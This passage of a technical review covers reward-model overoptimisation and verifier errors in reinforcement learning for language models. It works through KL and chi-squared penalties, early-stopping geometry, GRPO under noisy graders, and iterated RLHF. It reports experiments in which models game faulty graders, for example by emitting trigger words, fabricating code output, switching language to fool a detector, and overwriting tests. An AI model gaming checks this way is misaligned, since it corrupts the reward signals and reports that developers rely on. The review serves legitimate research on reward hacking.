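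$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. If $d$ and $d_0$ are the discounted shares of time that $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ spend on a pair, $\chi^2$ is the sum of $(d-d_0)^2/d_0$ over all pairs.

To prove this, we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under $\pi_0$. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder whose variance is $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$ can change the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

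In the three-answer example, the bound guarantees that at least 59 per cent of answers are correct at $\lambda = 2$ (the actual figure is 66), 79 per cent at $\lambda = 5$ (88), 77 per cent at $\lambda = 10$ (80) and 35 per cent at $\lambda = 20$ (35). A developer who stopped where the bound is highest, near $\lambda = 6.5$, would get 88 per cent correct, within one percentage point of the best possible.

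However, the developer would need to know $\rho$ or a safe underestimate of it. A sample of 100 responses from the reference policy has a 37 per cent chance of containing no persuasive wrong answer. In that case, the estimated correlation would be 1 and the formula would give a penalty of zero. The theorem also requires that $\pi$ only does things that $\pi_0$ sometimes does, and that both standard deviations are finite.

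The chi-squared term restrains rare behaviour much more than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example, moving from errors above 1,000 to errors above a million cut the KL more than 500-fold, but $\chi^2$ is about 100 in both cases. (The theorem doesn't cover that example, because those errors have infinite variance.)

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the bound can be useless even when raising the proxy reward also raises the true one. In their construction for $\rho = 0.5$, two-thirds of prompts have a good answer and a bad answer, and the base policy gives each half the time. Good answers have a true and proxy reward of 1, while bad ones have a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0. On the remaining prompts, the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is −1, whatever the model does. Always giving the good answer would raise the average true reward from 0 to 0.67, but the bound guarantees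 only that it won't fall below −0.49. The bound is no higher than zero for any other change, so a developer who maximised it would leave the policy unchanged.

For a language model, subtracting each prompt's average proxy reward, as GRPO does, fixes this particular case. The low correlation comes entirely from differences between prompts, which the policy can't exploit. Removing those differences raises the correlation to 1 and leaves the proxy gain unchanged, so the bound equals the true gain of 0.67. The bound also can't exceed zero when the base policy is already the best one for the proxy, or when every improvement involves actions the base policy never takes. Subtracting the average doesn't help in either case.

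Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, for example, the true reward is low total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. When trained on the proxy alone, the autonomous cars blocked the motorway's slip roads, so motorway traffic moved fast while cars on the slip roads waited. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

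| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
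| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising any of the proxies without a penalty made the true reward much worse than the base policy's. Penalties prevented most of this loss, and the chi-squared penalty did best of those shown, although for the chatbot its lead over KL was smaller than the spread between KL runs. The results overstate how well all the penalties work, because choosing the best weight requires knowing the true reward. The chatbot's true reward was itself a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

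The large difference in insulin dosing comes from penalising where the policy ends up as well as what it does at each step. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, an agent leaves a good state with a probability of 1 per cent per step and can't return. Raising that probability to 2 per cent barely changes the agent's choices, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it cuts the good state's share of time from a half to a third. They prove that a penalty on action probabilities alone, in almost any form, can't guarantee an improvement in general. The two kinds of penalty are the same when a language model writes a single response to a prompt, so the distinction matters mainly for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

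### The geometry of stopping early

A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits the pair times the reward there. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to treat the problem geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies. These points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is the direction in which its return rises fastest. A proxy reward is good when the angle between its direction and the true reward's is small.

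With the three kinds of answer, the solid is a triangle whose corners are "always correct", "always plain wrong" and "always persuasive wrong". The angle between the true and proxy directions is 71 degrees. If training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the true reward rises at first because the angle is less than 90 degrees. The policy moves in a straight line until plain wrong answers disappear, when 53 per cent of answers are correct and 47 per cent are persuasive and wrong. It is then on an edge of the triangle, and the proxy can rise further only if the policy moves along that edge towards "always persuasive wrong", which reduces the true reward to zero.

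(Soft updates reach 89 per cent correct from the same start because they change each probability in proportion to its size, so rare persuasive answers grow slowly at first.)

The stopping rule follows from the angles. Suppose the developer knows only that the true direction is within $\theta$ of the proxy's. A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy direction is sure not to lower the true reward if $\varphi + \theta$ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$. The proxy gained per unit of distance is its steepest possible slope times $\cos\varphi$. So training should stop when

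$$\text{proxy gained per unit of distance} < \sin\theta \times \text{steepest possible slope}.$$

In the triangle, $\sin 71°$ is about 0.94. The first stretch runs at the full slope and the second at only 19 per cent of it, so the rule stops training at the corner where the path turns, with 53 per cent of answers correct. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.)

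Karwowski and colleagues ran about 30,000 small experiments on grids, trees and random problems. They used random reward functions as the true rewards and blended in a second one to make each proxy. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The rule prevented every fall, but it also lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment, because it has to stop as soon as *any* true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

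The rule needs an upper limit on $\theta$, and if the limit is too low, the protection can fail completely. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from a small number of expert judgements of the true reward. Calculating visit frequencies for a large system also takes a lot of computation, and the results are imprecise.

### Errors that help

Some errors in a proxy reward do no harm, and a few speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) traces which responses gain probability under policy-gradient training and classifies errors by their effect on the true reward. An error is usually harmless if the response's proxy reward is below the policy's average, because training lowers that response's probability whatever its exact score. The main exception is an error on a response that should have had the highest score.

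Errors on very improbable responses are also harmless for a while. Under the theorem, we can ignore an error only if the response's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. This fits the three-answer example, where persuasive wrong answers started at 0.01 per cent and eventually took over.

More surprisingly, ordinary gradient training can get stuck on decent but imperfect responses, because it changes rare responses slowly however good they are. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 per cent, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.64. Probability times advantage, which determines how strongly training favours a response, is then about 176 times as large for the mediocre response as for the best one, so the policy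 shifts towards the mediocre one. Once that response holds nearly all the probability, the gradient almost vanishes and progress stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long, and that scoring the mediocre response as badly as the worst ones prevents it.

The effect is milder with soft updates. With accurate rewards, the best response overtakes the mediocre one at $\lambda = 26.5$. If the proxy scores the mediocre response at −1, the best response makes up half of all responses by $\lambda = 3.5$. But by the covariance identity, accurate rewards at first raise the true reward about 160 times as fast as the faulty proxy does. The error therefore helps a developer who trains long enough to reach the best response, but hurts one who stops early.

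The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple softmax policy. Shang and colleagues tested it by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, half a point for each constraint, and the other gave one point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring could teach both. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, partial credit succeeded on a pair of unequal difficulty and all-or-nothing scoring failed.

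These results cast doubt on the usual practice of choosing a reward model by how many pairs of responses it ranks correctly. Shang and colleagues propose an adjusted score, which ignores wrong rankings when the worse response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The adjusted score usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The three-answer example suggests one reason. The adjusted score correctly counts the persuasive answers as a harmful error, but they are so rare at the start that the proxy still scores 98.6 per cent.

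## Do mistakes by an automatic grader break the guarantee?

An answer checker or a set of code tests scores each response 1 or 0, so it can err only by passing a wrong answer or failing a right one. Random mistakes weaken the training signal without changing its direction. But if one kind of wrong answer always passes, training can make that kind more common.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a grader passes wrong answers at rate $a$ and fails right ones at rate $b$, whatever else the response contains. If the model's true success rate is $p$, the average reward is

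$$(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the average reward is $0.1 + 0.7p$. A model that is right half the time scores 0.45, and one that is always right scores 0.8. Both scores are too low, but the better model still gets the higher one, as it does whenever $a + b$ is below 1. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.7$, the average reward is $0.6 - 0.3p$, so training that raises the reward lowers the success rate. When $a + b = 1$, the average reward does not depend on $p$.

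The covariance identity implies that, under exact training, the true success rate $p$ rises at a speed proportional to $(1-a-b)\,p(1-p)$. Random mistakes therefore don't break monotone improvement if $a + b$ is below 1 on every prompt. If the answer key is wrong for a question, this condition fails on that question, because the grader rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answer in the key.

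*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) writes $J$ for $1-a-b$ and studies how it affects GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers shrinks from 2.0 to 1.4 for a model that succeeds half the time, and from 10 to 1.7 for one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Random mistakes therefore slow training most near the end. The paper predicts that, in training without a KL penalty, the remaining failure rate after $t$ steps falls as $1/t^2$ if the grader passes every right answer, but only as $1/t$ if it fails some of them.

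They checked the threshold by adding mistakes to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The kind of mistake also mattered. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at $J = 0.3$ the model scored 16.0 when most mistakes were rejected right answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with an accurate grader.

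Some models learn well despite many random grading errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Its average score stayed within one percentage point of the error-free run at error rates up to 20 per cent, and within about two points at 30 per cent. They warn that their confidence intervals allow for larger losses and that the figures don't establish a general threshold. When Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi include, reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. At 50 per cent, where $J$ is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent, where $J$ is 0.4 and learning should in theory only slow down.

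A rising test score doesn't prove that the grader is informative. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may amplify useful behaviors that the model already has, or the test problems may have been in its training data.

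### GRPO's success rate from round to round

Even with a perfect grader, GRPO's success rate can fall between rounds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives a formula for the success rate on a single prompt. The analysis leaves out clipping and uses exact averages instead of samples. In each round, the new policy maximises the average advantage minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy.

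If the previous policy succeeded with probability $p$, its rewards have a standard deviation of $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A right answer then has an advantage of $(1-p)/s$ and a wrong one $-p/s$, a difference of $1/s$. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage, and rescales. All right answers get the same factor and so do all wrong ones, so the odds of success are the reference policy's odds times the ratio of the two factors:

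$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{k-1}(1-p_{k-1})}}\right).$$

(Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The calculation below omits it.)

Suppose the reference policy succeeds 10 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 1. These figures are a calculation from the formula, not measurements from a training run:

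| Round | Success before | Standard deviation | Reference odds multiplied by | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 28.0 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.757 | 0.429 | 10.3 | 0.534 |
| 3 | 0.534 | 0.499 | 7.4 | 0.452 |

Success then settles at about 0.453. The fall comes from dividing by the standard deviation $s$, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight by $s$. The effective weight rises from 0.30 in the first round to 0.43 in the second and 0.50 in the third. Each round measures the penalty from the same reference policy, so a heavier penalty keeps the new policy's success rate closer to the original 10 per cent. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, would reach 0.451 in one round with $\beta = 0.5$ and stay there.

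Under the formula, such falls cannot happen when the reference policy succeeds at least half the time, because each rise then moves the success rate further from 50 per cent, which lowers $s$ and reduces the effective penalty. If $\beta$ is below about 0.75, they cannot happen whatever the starting success rate, because the first round then raises success far enough above 50 per cent.

Mroueh tested the theory with $\beta = 0.1$ on a half-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Average success on the test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent, though success on some questions oscillated. At that $\beta$, the formula multiplies the reference odds by at least 485 million. Success should then be near-certain on any question that the reference model solves one time in a million. The real run fell far short because neural-network training doesn't solve each round's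 problem exactly. The oscillations therefore probably have another cause, such as sampling noise or incomplete optimisation.

### What "monotonic" means in noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, builds on this formula. Its proposition titled "Monotonic improvement" states only that success in every round $k$ is higher than under the fixed starting policy, $p_k > p_{\text{ref}}$. This follows from the formula because the exponential is always greater than 1. The proposition doesn't guarantee that each round improves on the last. The sequence 0.757, 0.534, 0.452 satisfies it because every figure is above 0.1, yet success falls twice.

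The paper also gives a lower bound on the gain from one policy to the next, and maximising that bound would give monotone improvement in the usual sense. With accurate rewards, however, the bound is never positive. Moving a given amount of probability raises success by at most that amount, and the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is at most a half, so the penalty in the bound is at least as large as the predicted gain. Leaving the policy unchanged therefore maximises the bound. The bound can be positive when the grader makes random mistakes, but El Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't maximise it.

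Their main result about noise is a proof that random mistakes make the success rate settle at a lower level. The mistakes change the exponent in the formula to $J/(\beta\tilde s)$, where $\tilde s$ is the standard deviation of the grader's rewards. In the example above, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the formula gives 0.417, 0.318 and 0.332, and the success rate settles at 0.330 instead of 0.453.

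They conclude that longer training can't recover the loss. That is true for a fixed $\beta$, but in the formula, cutting $\beta$ from 1 to about 0.71 brings the final success rate back to 0.453. Without a KL penalty, Rad and colleagues predict that random mistakes slow training but don't change the final success rate. Gupta and Joshi point out that with a penalty, success in Rad and colleagues' analysis also settles at a level that depends on $J$.

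### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows $a$ and $b$, the correction in El Mansouri and colleagues replaces each reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}.$$

With the running rates, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14, so right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. Standard GRPO would undo this change, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The method therefore divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that accurate rewards would have, or uses Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

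The grader's error rates were estimated on a held-out fifth of the training data, by corrupting half the correct answers and recording how often the grader accepted corrupted answers and rejected correct ones. The table gives final accuracy with Dr. GRPO. The mathematics results are for GSM8K, and the last two columns are percentages.

| Model and task | Source of mistakes | $a$ | $b$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
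|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Random flips | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Random flips | 0.40 | 0.50 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | Random flips | 0.10 | 0.20 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Reward model | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | Reward model | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, code | Reward model | 0.53 | 0.23 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
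| Llama-3.2-1B, code | Reward model | 0.53 | 0.23 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

The gains are consistent, but they may have little to do with knowing the error rates. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average already cancels $a$, so the correction only divides every advantage by $J$. Apart from the step size, that is the same as multiplying the KL penalty by $J$, and a developer could find a good penalty weight by trial and error. Llama-3.2-1B also did better with corrected rewards than with accurate ones (71.0 against 65.7 per cent), and removing a bias can't explain that. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Gupta and Joshi add that these runs used no clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected score by about six points.

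*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes a second correction, which needs only $b$. A small model rechecks some of the answers that the rule-based grader rejected, and the share it overturns gives a running estimate of $b$. The paper reports that this version was more stable under heavy noise than one that uses both rates. Both versions assume that the grader's mistakes are random among right answers and among wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction failed, even with the true error rates, when Zhu and Kang trained on answer keys containing a model's own wrong answers.

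### Mistakes that the model can trigger

The rate $a$ is an average over the wrong answers that the model currently writes. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's responses are right, and the grader passes all of them. It also passes one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 1 per cent of responses, and fails the other 69 per cent. At first $a$ is only 1.4 per cent. If every wrong answer had that same chance of passing, exact training would approach perfect success. But the soft update multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so there is still one passing wrong answer for every 30 right ones. Training ends with 97 per cent right answers, and $a$ rises to 100 per cent because all the remaining wrong answers pass.

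In this idealised case success stops short of perfection but never falls. It can fall in a neural network, where a change that makes one response more likely can make another less likely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for ordinary gradient training with a grader that passes every right answer. Let $g_R$, $g_E$ and $g_F$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of right answers, wrong answers that pass, and answers that fail. Let $q$ be the share of passing answers that are wrong. This share grows exactly when

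$$(g_E - g_R)\cdot(g_R - g_F) + q\,\lVert g_E - g_R\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the change that favours right answers over failing ones also favours passing errors over right answers. The second is never negative and tends to grow with $q$, so it tends to add more to the spread of errors when they are already common. In a small simulation, success rose throughout when $q$ started at 10 per cent, rose and then fell when it started at 30 per cent, and fell from the outset when it started at 50 per cent. The grader's average reward rose in all three cases.

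In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built particular mistakes into an otherwise perfect grader. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums with several decimal numbers, for up to 500 steps. With an accurate grader, the success rate rose from about 20 to about 90 per cent.

| Built-in mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | Slower start, similar final success |
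| Fails right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Passes answers within a set percentage of the truth | Success stalls |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | Success stalls |
| Passes anything containing "python" | Success falls almost to zero |

The model could learn to avoid being wrongly failed. When the grader failed every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

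The two trigger words differ in the behaviour that goes with them. A model that opens with "Certainly" still works through the sum, while one that writes "python" produces code it can't run and then makes up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of responses that contain the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm.

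The initial error rate predicted the final result poorly. In one test, the grader accepted some wrong answers that were too high and some that were too low. Making it reject one of these two kinds reduced the initial error rate but made the final result worse, apparently because training then pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

### Graders in practice

Real graders differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. On one mathematics test in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. For both graders $a + b$ is at most about 0.5, so random mistakes at these rates would only slow training.

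But the judge's mistakes are often easy to trigger. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to approve empty openings, and 94 per cent of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which five of ten runs against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

Models don't always learn to exploit faulty code tests. Incomplete tests for one set of Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems, and the false passes didn't grow over 800 steps. The risk is greater when a model can overwrite the tests. Khalifa and colleagues found that two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. In a separate experiment, they first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2 per cent of which contained this kind of cheating.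 Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

These error rates also change with the model being graded. One checker caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers written by a weaker model but 17 per cent of those written by a stronger one, so $a$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. That checker had no answer key, and the experiment didn't involve training, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

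Occasional correct grading can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader on one step in ten got most runs past the plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

Moya and colleagues instead check some of the passing responses for true correctness. They then add a term to the training update to make the errors they find less likely, after removing any part of that term that would change how fast the grader's reward rises. They tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace every digit in a sequence, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct, and 30 per cent of the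 examples used to train the starting model were wrong answers that passed the grader. After 20 rounds of GRPO alone, 99.4 per cent of responses passed but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With the added term, 97.2 per cent were correct when every passing response was checked, and 95.2 per cent when a quarter were checked.

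## Does repeating the loop with fresh feedback keep performance rising?

When a reward model is faulty, developers can collect new judgements of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and run another round. Without the new judgements, another round would only optimise the policy further against the same faulty reward model.

### Repeating with the same reward

Suppose each round's KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, measures distance from the *previous* round's policy. An exact round is then a soft update with step size $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so after $K$ rounds

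$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{K\lambda\tilde r(y)}.$$

$K$ rounds therefore give the same policy as one round optimized with penalty weight $\beta/K$ instead of $\beta$. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives this for image generators and calls it accumulated tilting. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves it for language models.

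In the three-answer example, correct answers score 0.8 on the proxy, plain wrong ones 0 and persuasive wrong ones 1. With $\lambda = 5$ in every round, the policy changes like this:

| Round | Total $\lambda$ | Correct | Persuasive wrong | KL from previous policy | KL from starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 2.75 |
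| 6 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 4.12 |

After the first round, each policy stays close to the previous one, so a developer who monitored only that distance would not notice the share of correct answers falling from 88 to 7 per cent. If the penalty always measured distance from the starting policy instead, each exact round would produce the same policy again, with 88 per cent of answers correct.

Developers can also use both penalties. If the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has weight $\beta_0$, the total pressure approaches $1/\beta_0$ however many rounds they run. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta_0 = 0.15$, the example settles at 88 per cent correct. The diffusion paper recommends including a penalty that refers back to the starting policy. It reports that adding one to an existing method for image generators led to fewer of the white backgrounds that the model had learned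 to exploit, while the reward stayed high.

Compounding helps when the reward is correct. Suppose a checker passes only correct answers, and a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 16 responses has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a correct answer. At $\lambda = 2$ a round, that chance rises to 11 per cent after one round and 57 per cent after two, so the model has many more correct answers to learn from in later rounds.

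Real training can also depart from this algebra. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resetting the reference policy during training improved results on a summarisation task. They found that resets led to flatter regions, where small changes to the network's parameters have little effect on the reward, and that the proxy was more accurate there. The formula does not account for flatness because it assumes that every round reaches its exact optimum. Their theory covers continuous actions, not text, so support for this explanation comes mainly from the experiments.

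### What new labels can correct

Labellers can correct an error only if they see examples of it. If they compare 1,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy in the three-answer example, on average only six pairs set a correct answer against a persuasive wrong one. One round at $\lambda = 5$ exploits the error, raising persuasive wrong answers from 1 to 8 per cent of responses. About 141 pairs in 1,000 then make that comparison, which provides the data needed to correct the error.

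If the retrained reward model scores persuasive wrong answers at 0 and leaves the other scores unchanged, a second round that starts from the original policy reaches 96 per cent correct. A second round that continues from the first round's policy reaches 99.8 per cent.

The covariance identity shows what the reward model has to get right. The covariance between true and proxy reward can be written as an average over pairs of responses:

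$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,\tilde r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\lambda}\Big[\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big(\tilde r(y)-\tilde r(y')\big)\Big].$$

A pair adds to the covariance if the proxy ranks it correctly and subtracts from it if the proxy ranks it wrongly. Each pair counts in proportion to how often the current policy produces it. In the example, the wrong rankings outweigh the right ones once persuasive wrong answers are more than four times as common as plain wrong ones.

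The true reward rises in every round only if the reward model is accurate on the comparisons that the next policy will make common. But the labels cover the previous policy's outputs, which may rarely include those comparisons. Shorter rounds reduce this mismatch because the policy changes less before new labels arrive.

More labels from the starting policy don't necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model fitted to one policy's responses is the best available approximation only for those responses. If the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, it may be wrong about a later policy's responses even with unlimited data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses throughout PPO training made the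 true reward rise faster.

Labellers must also be able to recognise the error. If persuasive wrong answers fool them too, fresh labels will confirm the faulty scores.

### Refreshed feedback since 2022

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they blamed on a lack of data there. To get more data, they had crowdworkers talk to the best policies so far, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They deployed several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both this project and Meta's Llama 2 typically repeated the cycle about once a week.

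A controlled test compared two 52-billion-parameter policies, each trained using about 44,000 comparisons of model responses. The first policy's comparisons all used responses from early models. The second's were divided equally between early models, models improved by picking the best of several responses, and policies from the repeated loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the datasets were the same size, the advantage must come from which responses the labellers saw.

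The final reward model agreed with human choices on 74 per cent of comparisons between responses from early models, but on only 67 per cent of those from policies trained in the loop. Good responses are harder to tell apart, so the reward model has to make finer distinctions each round. Crowdworkers' scores also did not match the reward model's predictions, which means the fresh labels had not removed overoptimisation.

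In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) make the rounds as short as possible by updating the reward model and the policy as each set of labels arrives. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. It also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose informative comparisons, so fresh labels may account for only part of the reduction in labels needed. Their forecast of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

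### Four rounds with a simulated judge

The most detailed study of overoptimisation over repeated rounds is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025). They trained a 410-million-parameter policy using reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward.

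In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the judge picked the better response in each pair, and a new reward model learned from those choices. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a very light KL penalty, which left the policy free to overoptimise. Most set-ups ran with eight random seeds, and one ran with four.

In the first round, the average true reward collapsed and turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the average stayed positive at that KL with every method of handling the preference data, provided each round restarted from the base policy.

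They compared three ways to use the accumulated labels:

- Pooling all labels from every round gave the best results, especially at a KL of between 50 and 200.
- Drawing a sample of fixed size from all rounds did less well.
- Using only the latest round's labels did slightly worse than sampling.

Pooling must help partly because it provides more labels, since by the fourth round the pool is four times as large as each of the other two datasets. The result for the latest labels is better evidence that fresh labels help, because that reward model prevented the collapse with no more labels than the first round's model had.

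The three-answer example suggests why older labels still matter. After two rounds at $\lambda = 5$, plain wrong answers have almost disappeared, and only about one pair in 1,000 compares a plain wrong answer with a correct one. A reward model trained only on pairs from this stage learns little about plain wrong answers. If the next round restarts from the base policy, 69 per cent of its first responses will be plain wrong answers.

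Combining the reward models was less effective than pooling the data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Both methods run every earlier reward model during training, so they need more compute each round.

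The average gap between proxy and true reward narrowed from round to round. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, though, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design. Wolf and colleagues also found that the full distributions of the two rewards moved apart again at high KL in every round, even where the averages were close.

### Restarting or continuing

The choice of starting policy for each round mattered a great deal. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the last policy, the runs couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and the average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. This result contradicts the paper's general statement that the final round was the best for every method. Starting partway between the previous round's starting and final policies produced steady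 improvement, but the most overoptimised runs still didn't recover.

In theory, a corrected reward model should be able to rescue a policy that continues. When the reward model $\tilde r_k$ changes from round to round, exact updates give

$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde r_k(y)\Big).$$

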